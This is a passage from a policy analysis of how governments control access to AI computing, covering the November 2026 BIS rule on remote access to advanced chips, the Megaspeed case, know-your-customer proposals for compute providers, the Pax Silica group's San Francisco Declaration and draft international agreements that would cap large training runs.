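The law firm Wiley traces the gap to January 2009 in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS advised then that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud fell outside its rules, and it repeated the advice in 2014. In June 2026, BIS reminded exporters that the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad still applied, according to *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. A Chinese laboratory therefore could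 not buy a thousand H100s for a building in Malaysia without a licence. But on the usual reading of the 2009 advice, a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them all to the laboratory without either breaking American law.

### What a provider would ask, record and report

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argued that renting could be easier to control than selling. A government cannot recall an exported chip, and the new owner can combine it with others. A provider can switch off a rented chip, and it knows how much each customer uses because it bills by the chip-hour. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned renting controlled chips to China. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban and proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme instead. They expected American providers to lose customers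 under a ban while China built its own capacity or found other suppliers.

The duties would begin at a threshold of total FLOP, set at first near the amount used to train GPT-4. Suppose an unknown company asks for 8,000 H100s for 90 days. At full speed the chips would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Real training runs manage perhaps 40 per cent of full speed, which leaves about 2.5 × 10²⁵, slightly more than common estimates for GPT-4. The order would cross the threshold, and the provider would then do the following:

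1. Ask for the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered office, tax number, directors and board members.
2. Ask for the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the company or exercises substantial control over it.
3. Check the answers against government registries at home and abroad.
4. Ask in general terms what the computing is for, and who else will use it if the customer plans to sublet.
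5. Compare the customer with a "high-risk" profile written by the government, and report any match. Warning signs include a place on a sanctions list, unexplained funding, heavy data traffic to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.
6. Monitor the account at a high level. If a customer said it would only run a finished model but its usage looks like training, the provider reassesses it.
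7. Keep a record of each large order it accepts or refuses.

For customers whose computing use starts small and grows, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and a cut-off at 100 per cent if the checks are still incomplete. They expect few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less than a frontier developer or about as much.

None of these steps requires the provider to read a customer's code or data. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to do so. This protects trade secrets, but the provider then has to rely mostly on what the customer says the work is for. The number of chips, the way they are networked and the hours they run give some indication of the purpose but can't confirm it, because training a model and running one for millions of users can both keep thousands of chips busy.

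American banks have followed a similar rule for decades, reporting cash transactions above $10,000. Some customers broke their deposits into smaller ones to avoid the reports, and Congress eventually made this "structuring" a crime. A developer could likewise divide a project among several accounts or providers. A provider can check whether one customer is behind several of its own accounts, but to detect a project split between providers, rivals would have to compare customers, which American antitrust law may restrict. Egan and Heim point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without showing each other the rest.

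Enforcement took even longer in banking, where regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985 and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. US financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. A compute scheme would cost much less at first, because only a handful of customers train models on that scale. However, a fixed threshold would cover more customers each year.

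The US government tried to introduce such a duty. In January 2021, President Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign account holders in order to stop cyberattacks. The Biden administration's AI order of October 2023 also called for reports on foreign customers who train large models. The department proposed a rule covering both in January 2024, but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the 2023 order a year later. The government eventually used export law instead to regulate rented compute, concentrating on customers from China and other embargoed countries.

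### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing capacity for training AI models. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it was one of Nvidia's biggest customers and that Nvidia's directory still listed it as an official cloud partner in late November 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's chip deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

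American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed helped Chinese customers obtain controlled chips. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments announced that Justice had taken the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and describes its activities as "lawful business" (The Straits Times, *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). Singapore is conducting its own investigation (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026).

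The allegations could involve two kinds of conduct. If Megaspeed sent restricted chips into China without a licence, it broke rules that have existed since 2022. If it kept the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, it did something that BIS had treated as outside its rules since 2009. An investigator has to establish where thousands of processors are and, in the rental case, who logged in to them. Customs records help locate the chips but are of little use in identifying who used them.

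On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason given, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. BIS can list a company on the basis of risk, without the proof a criminal court would need, and it did not state that any diversion had taken place. Officials will refuse licence applications by default, so the companies will struggle to buy new American chips, though they keep the ones they have.

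The seven names also show that a list is an awkward tool against companies that are easy to set up. The Affiliates Rule is suspended until at least January 2027, so BIS has to name each subsidiary, and a new eighth company would not be on the list until BIS added it.

### Estimates of diversion

Nobody knows exactly how many chips have been diverted. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range suggests that outsiders can observe little of the smuggling.

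The latest figure, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is much larger, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). In an example from Sastry and colleagues, 20,000 H100s draw 25 megawatts, or 1.25 kilowatts each. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s, or 6 per cent of the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in May 2026. If many of the chips are newer than the H100, there are probably fewer of them, because each draws more power, but they do more computing for the same electricity.

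The first estimate covers smuggling in a single year, while the second is a cumulative total. Neither includes chips abroad that Chinese customers use remotely. Before November 2026, Chinese companies could rent such chips openly, so they had less reason to pay smugglers. Ending such rentals may therefore increase smuggling.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the public comments on it afterwards. Its central provision requires a licence to export AI chips, pass them on from one foreign country to another or transfer them within a country if two conditions hold:

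- The chips are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. That group has more than twenty members, including China, Iran and North Korea.
- The person sending or transferring the chips has "knowledge" of this. In American export law the term includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot escape by avoiding obvious questions.

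Officials will review applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban. It applies to data centres in Norway or Japan as much as to those in Malaysia. American export rules often exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption is not available here. A server built in Taiwan is still controlled if it contains covered chips.

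The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 TPP, the speed score that BIS uses for individual chips, added up over all the chips to which the customers have access. An H100 scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The limit equals about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which score roughly 36,000 each. Because the limit is fixed, it will take fewer chips to reach it as each generation gets faster.

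Training at 40 per cent of full speed, 760 H100s would need a little over two years to match the compute used to train GPT-4, and more than fifty years to match the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used for Grok 4. Under the limit, a laboratory could run small experiments or use finished models on a modest scale, but it could not train a frontier model in a useful time.

BIS measures how much computing power a customer can use at one time, whereas Egan and Heim would have measured how much it uses in total. The two methods catch different customers. A customer who rents 700 H100s for ten years stays below the American threshold, while one who rents 1,000 for a single day exceeds it, even though a day's work on 1,000 chips is less than half a per cent of the computing used to train GPT-4. Capacity is simpler to check, because the operator knows it when signing the contract and does not have to keep a running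 total.

A customer might try to stay below the limit by spreading its work over several buildings. BIS therefore adds up the chips in "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Four hundred H100s in Singapore and another four hundred in nearby Johor, Malaysia, would come to 12.6 million TPP if the operator ran them as one system. Renting 700 chips from each of five unrelated providers is harder to catch. That arrangement would be awkward for training, which needs fast connections between chips, but would work well for answering users' questions, because each site can handle its own share.

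Operators still have duties after they buy the chips. Suppose a provider in Norway buys 5,000 H100s to serve a bank and two universities, and the bank later leaves. A Chinese company offers to rent 1,000 of the idle chips, which have a combined TPP of 15.8 million. The provider needs an American licence to accept, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with Nvidia. BIS says operators who were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's statements about the legal status of these earlier deals contestable, an understandable view given the advice of 2009 and 2014.

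The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS exempted them on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security, but they can run on the same processors as a language model. A Chinese social media company could rent several thousand chips for recommendations and use some of them to train a model at night. To detect this, the operator would have only the general signs that Egan and Heim describe.

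### The licence requirement for five countries

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS cites a higher than normal risk of diversion, and the commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials. Exporters that meet certain reporting requirements do not need this licence for chips going to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent.

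Under that exception, Microsoft can build a data centre in Johor without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian company building there has to apply for one. The distinction has a security rationale, since American companies may be easier for Washington to supervise. It also gives American companies a large commercial advantage over the local industry that these governments have been trying to build up.

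The choice of countries is hard to reconcile with the same document's repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, whose tiers the administration had criticised for downgrading friendly countries. Other countries have gained easier access to chips through bilateral deals. In July 2026 BIS allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there to receive AI chips without a licence, as it announced in its *News and Updates*. The agency mentioned the Emirates' military partnership with the United States, commitment to preventing diversion and promise to match their investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure.

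The governments on the list of five had already begun to act against diversion. Singapore was investigating Megaspeed before the rule appeared, and Malaysia had required permits for exports of AI chips since July 2025. The new rule gives them a further reason, because BIS threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in the US export control system. These governments have no part in deciding what counts as tolerating evasion, though they can submit comments until 19 January 2027, as any company can.

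### Early effects on Chinese laboratories

By 5 December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. Because the total includes delays as well as cancellations, some of the business may return once operators get licences or find other customers.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training into China and run finished models abroad. That would fit the threshold, since a company can split running a model among small unconnected sites far more easily than a training run. The shift would also make training in China depend more on domestic chips, licensed H200s and smuggling.

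### One country's rule in place of a shared standard

The American rule attaches a legal duty to rented compute in almost every country, which no existing international agreement does. It took effect three days after BIS released it, faster than negotiators could have agreed on a common standard. Whether the rule can replace such a standard depends on what happens when a provider or customer does not want to cooperate.

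Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that customers who value their privacy might leave American providers for countries with looser rules if the United States acted alone. The 2026 rule largely avoids this problem because it applies to American chips whichever company runs them. A Chinese laboratory that moves from an American cloud to one in Indonesia gains nothing if both use Nvidia processors. It would have to find a provider with non-American chips, which at present mostly means Huawei's. The rule will keep this advantage over a KYC duty that binds only American companies for as long as Chinese chips remain scarce.

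However, the customers who do leave will mostly go to data centres in China, where American officials will know less about them. A foreign provider can tell an investigator how many chips a customer used last month and can switch them off if necessary, but American officials have no such way to monitor or shut down a cluster in Inner Mongolia. Egan and Heim drew the same contrast between rented and exported chips when they argued for supervised rental. BIS has promised case-by-case review, so it could still follow their advice by granting licences on condition that providers report what their customers use.

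Authority over a chip also gives the United States only indirect power over the company that owns it. American officials cannot search a data centre in Thailand without Thai consent. Their main threat is to withhold future chips, which should worry a provider that plans to expand but will have little effect on one that intends to keep its present machines until they wear out. To satisfy BIS, a provider has to find out who directly or indirectly owns its customers, but data protection law at home may restrict what it can pass on to a foreign agency. Under a shared standard, each government could collect these records from its own providers and exchange them when there was cause for suspicion. Financial intelligence units in 166 jurisdictions already exchange information this way through the Egmont Group.

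BIS has shown that it can punish large companies for transactions abroad. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for supplying Huawei with sensors and software that it had exported from outside the United States. In February the American company Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending chipmaking machines to China through its Korean subsidiary. These are strong precedents, but both companies do a lot of business that depends on good relations with Washington, and Bosch reported itself. The penalties also came years after the shipments, which Applied Materials made in 2021 and 2022 and Bosch began in 2020. If BIS takes four years to settle a case about rented compute, the customer will already have trained its model and several successors.

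The agency now has to supervise rentals worldwide under a rule it did not write. It said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the text. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this happen before. Local regulators could do much of the work more cheaply, because they can visit a building, compel its owner to produce records and read the company register in the original language. But they have less reason to do so for a rule that another government imposed on them and can tighten without asking.

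The rule's purpose is its main limitation as a substitute for Egan and Heim's scheme. BIS wants to know whether a large customer is from China or another embargoed country. If a provider establishes that the customer is French, Indian or Emirati, the rule does not address what that customer trains. Egan and Heim's scheme would have covered every customer above the threshold, including American ones, because it was also meant to help governments notice dangerous models wherever they came from. An export control cannot easily do that, since it has to treat some countries as the threat.

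Their model for the longer term was the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its members agree on recommendations, now forty, and write them into their own laws. It also publishes a list of countries that fail to apply them and asks its members to take extra care with customers there. The American rule of 2026 also has a list and penalties, but the listed countries had no say in the standard they are supposed to meet.

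## The Pax Silica group and its San Francisco Declaration

Western governments once ran their export controls jointly. In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial technology. A member could sell a listed item to a communist country only if all the others agreed.

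CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members applied its decisions through their own laws, and some did so badly. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway used false export papers to supply the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Members also had different stakes in the restricted trade. CoCom's restrictions on China were at first stricter than those on the Soviet Union. Britain wanted to trade with China, and in 1957 it dropped the stricter rules despite American objections. Most other members followed.

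The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia but not China. They agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses), but each government decides on its own licences and can't veto another's sale. For the most sensitive goods, a member only has to report when it approves a sale that another member recently refused.

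Any member can veto changes to the lists, because every change needs consensus. This was a reasonable concession for including Russia in the 1990s, when the aim was to stop weapons from reaching unstable regions. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, however, it was a target of Western export controls but, as a member, could still block new ones. Governments that wanted to control new technologies therefore worked in smaller groups or in parallel, as the Dutch and Japanese did with chipmaking machines in 2023. In September 2024 BIS encouraged such controls by waiving American licence requirements for exports of quantum computers and some chipmaking tools to countries with equivalent controls.

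### Pax Silica from December 2025

Pax Silica is the Trump administration's own small group. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it in Washington on 12 December 2025. It covers the whole supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the founding declaration with the United States that day, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD attended as guests.

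Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. Ten more signed at a second summit in June: the EU and three of its member states (Germany, the Netherlands and Greece), five Latin American countries (Panama, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Argentina and Chile) and Kazakhstan. That brought the total to 24, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*.

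Members of the group promise to reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers, find more reliable ones and encourage private investment in the supply chain. These promises are not legally binding. Tao (2026) reports in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* that the European Commission, which signed for the EU, confirmed that the founding declaration is a political statement. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics also find the group unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico.

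Members differ on the group's purpose. Some Indian commentators took it for a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The State Department has consistently described it as more about AI than semiconductors.

Washington also uses the group to promote light regulation. At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict rules. Such a group might accept a duty on compute providers to identify Chinese customers, but Egan and Heim's broader scheme, which would have covered every very large customer, would be harder for it to accept.

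### The text of November 2026

Ten members went further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a retreat Helberg convened. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Helberg told the *Financial Times* that chip design, manufacturing equipment and shipping ports may be spread over several countries. In his view, the signatories had agreed to treat their security as a shared responsibility.

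Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes the contents in detail. The signatories want to protect two kinds of asset:

- **Sensitive technologies** are goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that the AI supply chain needs. They include anything that would give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage, or "undue economic leverage", if it stole or acquired them.
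- **Critical infrastructure** means the physical and digital systems that support the supply chain and essential services. Ports, transport, communications, energy networks and logistics platforms all count. The text mentions hostile control of these systems and exposure of the data in them, as well as physical disruption.

These definitions are too broad to work as an export control. A Japanese exporter can check whether an AI chip needs an American licence by calculating its TPP and comparing it with 4,800. No such calculation shows whether a sale would create undue economic leverage, so the exporter would have to wait for Japan's government to turn the phrase into a list. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), points out that the signatories have not agreed on a common control list or on binding limits on exports to China. Radar Digital's *U.S. and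 nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

The text calls for stronger enforcement of the national policies that members already have. It also proposes five working groups:

1. Policy frameworks that favour innovation.
2. Adoption of AI in key sectors of the economy.
3. Cooperation on supply chains at every level of the technology.
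4. "Safe harbours" and hubs for supply chain security.
5. Security and resilience of AI technology.

The third and fifth are the most likely places for work on export controls. They could compare national lists, share the names of front companies or draft technical limits for members to adopt. CoCom's members did this kind of work for decades, but they also had an agreed procedure for deciding individual cases, which the Pax Silica countries lack.

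Suppose a Japanese company wants to sell an etching machine to a chip factory in China. Under CoCom, Japan would have needed every other member's consent if the machine was on the control list. Under Wassenaar, Japan decides for itself and reports certain refusals to the other members. The San Francisco Declaration also leaves the decision to Japan. Its partners could raise the sale in a working group, but Japan has not promised to tell them about it beforehand or to follow their advice.

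Pax Silica's practical projects are also at an early stage. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

In August the department invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", a cargo-checking system worth up to $50 million that would start in Panama. It would combine manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to flag risky cargo and let trusted shippers through faster. It might catch a crate of servers whose customs papers do not match the shipping records, but it would not stop a Chinese company from renting those servers in data centres abroad. As of 17 November,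 *Bureaucracy Times* could not confirm that anyone had won the contract.

### The European signatures

Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days of the ceremony. It is unclear whether they did. On 25 November China's official *Science and Technology Daily* still wrote of the United States and nine others. *Bureaucracy Times* also named only ten signatories in an article published on 3 December, but the article is datelined 17 November and may be out of date.

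The delay had procedural and political causes. The EU's member states did not authorise the Commission to negotiate until 11 November, and they had not finished their internal coordination in time for it to sign on the 15th. Several of them also disliked the draft, and Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported resistance three days before the ceremony. According to 观察者网, these governments thought the definitions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure were too loose and wanted objective criteria. They feared that Washington would otherwise define the terms itself and press them to restrict whatever it chose. The AI Diffusion Rule, which had put EU countries into different tiers, was a recent reason for that fear. Tao reports that France had been even more hostile in June, when French critics of Pax Silica spoke of an attempt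 to "colonize Europe".

The two sides also disagreed about what to call AI. The Trump administration wanted "Super Intelligence". The Commission, which has to apply an EU law on artificial intelligence, asked for a note saying that it understood the phrase to mean AI, and the final text has a footnote along those lines.

For chip controls, the Dutch signature would matter more than the European Commission's. The EU has a common list of dual-use goods, but national governments issue the licences and can add controls on grounds of public security, as the Dutch did for ASML's machines in 2023. The United States can negotiate with the Dutch government about lithography and with the Commission about everything else. *Pax Silica*, a Spanish analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, argues that Europe weakens its bargaining position by lacking a coherent semiconductor policy.

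### China's objection and the members' reply

The declaration does not name China, but Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) says the countries drew it up "with China in mind" and describes it as a message ahead of the meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen four days later.

A Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the agreement the next day. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said there should be "no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026). She said all parties should work together on developing and governing AI. When the reporter asked whether China would raise the declaration at the Shenzhen meeting,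 she said only that the two sides were in communication.

Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) was blunter, calling the group an "exclusive small circle" blockading the supply chain. It argued that because AI hardware depends on a division of labour between countries, excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the members' own companies of a large market. It added that a few countries cannot set the rules for a technology that concerns everyone.

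The economic argument has some merit, since chipmakers do lose sales when governments restrict exports. How much it matters depends on how far the members go, and so far they have restricted nothing through the declaration. The complaint about a small circle is harder to accept from China, which decides alone who may have its gallium and rare earths. Reducing dependence on suppliers that do this is one of Pax Silica's main aims. Still, other countries outside the group have a similar complaint about being subject to standards they did not help write, and they lack China's leverage over the United States.

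The members have not answered Mao directly, but their declaration suggests a reply. In it, they call themselves "aligned partners" and affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". Israel's representative, Erez Askal, who heads the National AI Directorate in the prime minister's office, came closest to defending the idea of a group. He argued that countries build technological sovereignty through "Collaborative Sovereignty and deep alliances" and not in isolation (Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026)). His argument explains why a small country would join but does not address China's complaint about those left out.

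### Ten members with different things to lose

CoCom's history suggests that Pax Silica could work without a treaty. CoCom's members kept common controls for more than forty years because they had a shared enemy, an agreed list and American aid, which Congress could cut off if a recipient sold strategic goods to that enemy. The San Francisco signatories have less in common than CoCom's members did.

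| Signatory | Main role in the AI supply chain | In Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, chipmaking machines, cloud computing | Yes |
| Japan | Chipmaking machines and materials | Yes |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Processor designs | Yes |
| Australia | Rare earths and other minerals | Yes |
| India | Engineers, a growing electronics industry | Yes |
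| Israel | Chip design | No |
| Singapore | Trade, chip manufacturing, data centres | No |
| UAE | Data centres, energy, investment | No |
| Qatar | Energy, investment | No |

One advantage of Pax Silica is that it includes four countries outside Wassenaar, among them Singapore and its Gulf members, where chips are traded or used in large numbers. But it does not include the Netherlands, home of the lithography machine maker ASML, or Taiwan, with its leading-edge chip factories. Lithography and leading-edge manufacturing are the two most concentrated steps in the supply chain. To jointly control finished chips or the machines that make them, the group would have to involve the Dutch and Taiwanese governments some other way, or rely on American law to reach their companies.

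Tighter controls would also cost some members far more than others. Japan's Tokyo Electron has recently earned around two-fifths of its revenue in China, and South Korea's memory companies own large plants there. Manufacturers in both countries need Chinese rare earths. Australia, by contrast, mines rare earths and gains customers when buyers look for an alternative to China. Qatar makes no chipmaking equipment, so it would lose almost nothing by agreeing to restrict it. If the working groups try to draft a common list, the countries with the most to contribute will have the strongest reasons to keep it short. A similar imbalance led Britain to break with CoCom over China in 1957.

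Legal authority varies too. Singapore has an export control law, but its government has said that it is not legally obliged to enforce another country's unilateral controls. In February 2025, prosecutors there charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Singapore's parliament or ministers would have to create any new offence, since a declaration cannot. Until they do, "stronger enforcement of national policies" can only mean enforcing the laws Singapore already has.

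Singapore signed the declaration but still became subject to a new American licence requirement when BIS's remote access rule took effect on 19 November. The rule lists Singapore as one of five countries that pose a diversion risk. India and Qatar, which signed alongside it, are not on that list, and the UAE has had its own exemption since July. On 17 November, China's foreign ministry condemned the rule as "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026* (2026).

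Singapore joined Pax Silica at its founding and signed both declarations, but neither signature exempted it from the American licence requirement for AI chips. There may be good reasons for this, given the Megaspeed investigation, and the San Francisco Declaration did not promise easier access to chips. But the Biden-era waiver of 2024 gave governments a definite benefit in return for matching American controls. If the United States wants the working groups to produce real controls, it could exempt members who adopt them from its own.

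## Proposals for an international agreement on large AI training runs

The American chip rules and the San Francisco Declaration are meant to keep technology away from other countries, but do not limit what a member's own companies may train. Since 2023, researchers have been drafting international agreements that would set such limits, and the idea has gained support inside the industry. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

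None of the drafts has become a treaty. They differ most in how they would keep a government in the agreement once its companies wanted to train larger models.

### How a compute threshold works

Most of the drafts depend on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets two thresholds, a "Moratorium Threshold" that states agree not to exceed and a "Danger Threshold" that triggers regulation. *new ai safety treaty paper out*, which reviews the proposals made since 2023, recommends a threshold above which developers would have to undergo audits.

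Belfield concedes that it would be more direct to regulate dangerous capabilities themselves. But developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it or even released it, and by then someone may have misused or stolen it. They can work out the compute beforehand, using a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, which is two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs:

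6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is close to the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, from 2024. The rule covers only the initial training on text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. An agreement has to specify whether the computing used for this step counts too.

The model in the example is above the European threshold and below the former American one. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. President Biden's order of October 2023, since revoked, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and mainly required developers to tell the government about their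 training plans, security and test results. Neither the Act nor the order banned training above its threshold.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would. They argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. The book's website carries a draft treaty, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with much lower thresholds:

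| Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it | Largest model below it, with 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Advance report to an international agency (draft treaty) | 0.1 billion parameters |
| 10²⁴ | Ban (draft treaty) | 11 billion parameters |
| 10²⁵ | Safety duties (EU) | 110 billion parameters |
| 10²⁶ | Reports to the government (US, revoked) | 1,100 billion parameters |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) estimates that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025.

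### Certified countries and closed markets

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Members would agree on minimum safety standards for frontier models. Each government would write the standards into law and supervise its own companies, and the organization would audit the governments.

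This arrangement is modeled partly on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it leaves penalties to other governments. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country falls short of ICAO standards, it can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. Under the AI plan, members would refuse goods whose supply chains contain AI from an uncertified country and could also refuse to sell that country AI chips.

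Governments are often reluctant to punish a trading partner because they bear the cost themselves while everyone shares the benefit. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade ban a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from an uncertified country would then risk its own certificate, so governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

This might work well against a small or medium-sized country. It is harder to imagine it working against the United States, whose companies own most of the world's AI compute, because few governments could ban every product made with American AI without badly damaging their own economies. Customs officers would also have to find out which AI systems had contributed to a shipment of car parts. Because the plan covers only civilian AI, a state could move a risky project into its defence ministry. Trager and colleagues also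 want limits on military AI, but they expect slower progress there.

Proponents of an international AI organisation hoped that states could agree on its structure within six months of a global summit. Governments have held several AI summits since then without creating it.

### Access to chips as the reward

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency and would reward its members with access to chips. The agency would grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes, most of which belong to the United States and its allies. Training large models would stay legal, but a developer would have to notify its government and submit a risk assessment before a frontier run. In time, the developer might also need permission, as it would for a rocket launch. Data centres would report how customers used their chips, and regulators could hold back a model that failed its safety tests. The agency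 would start by testing models, then monitor whether members applied the rules, and later try out inspections of data centres.

The Secure Chips Agreement would penalize countries whose regulation the agency had not certified by barring them from importing the most advanced chips. Governments could apply the same rule at home by barring companies from building up large clusters unless they accepted oversight. Belfield proposes introducing the agreement in stages, starting with a registry that gives each chip a unique number and ending by tying the agreement to the agency's safeguards.

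A few governments can withhold access to chips as a reward, which makes this design more practical than a ban on goods containing AI. But withholding chips can't penalize the United States, where most of the chips' designers are, and it will be less effective against China as Chinese factories improve. The United States also grants access to chips for other reasons. For example, the reasons BIS gave for exempting the United Arab Emirates from licensing were unrelated to how the Emirates regulate training.

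### Chips that enforce the limit themselves

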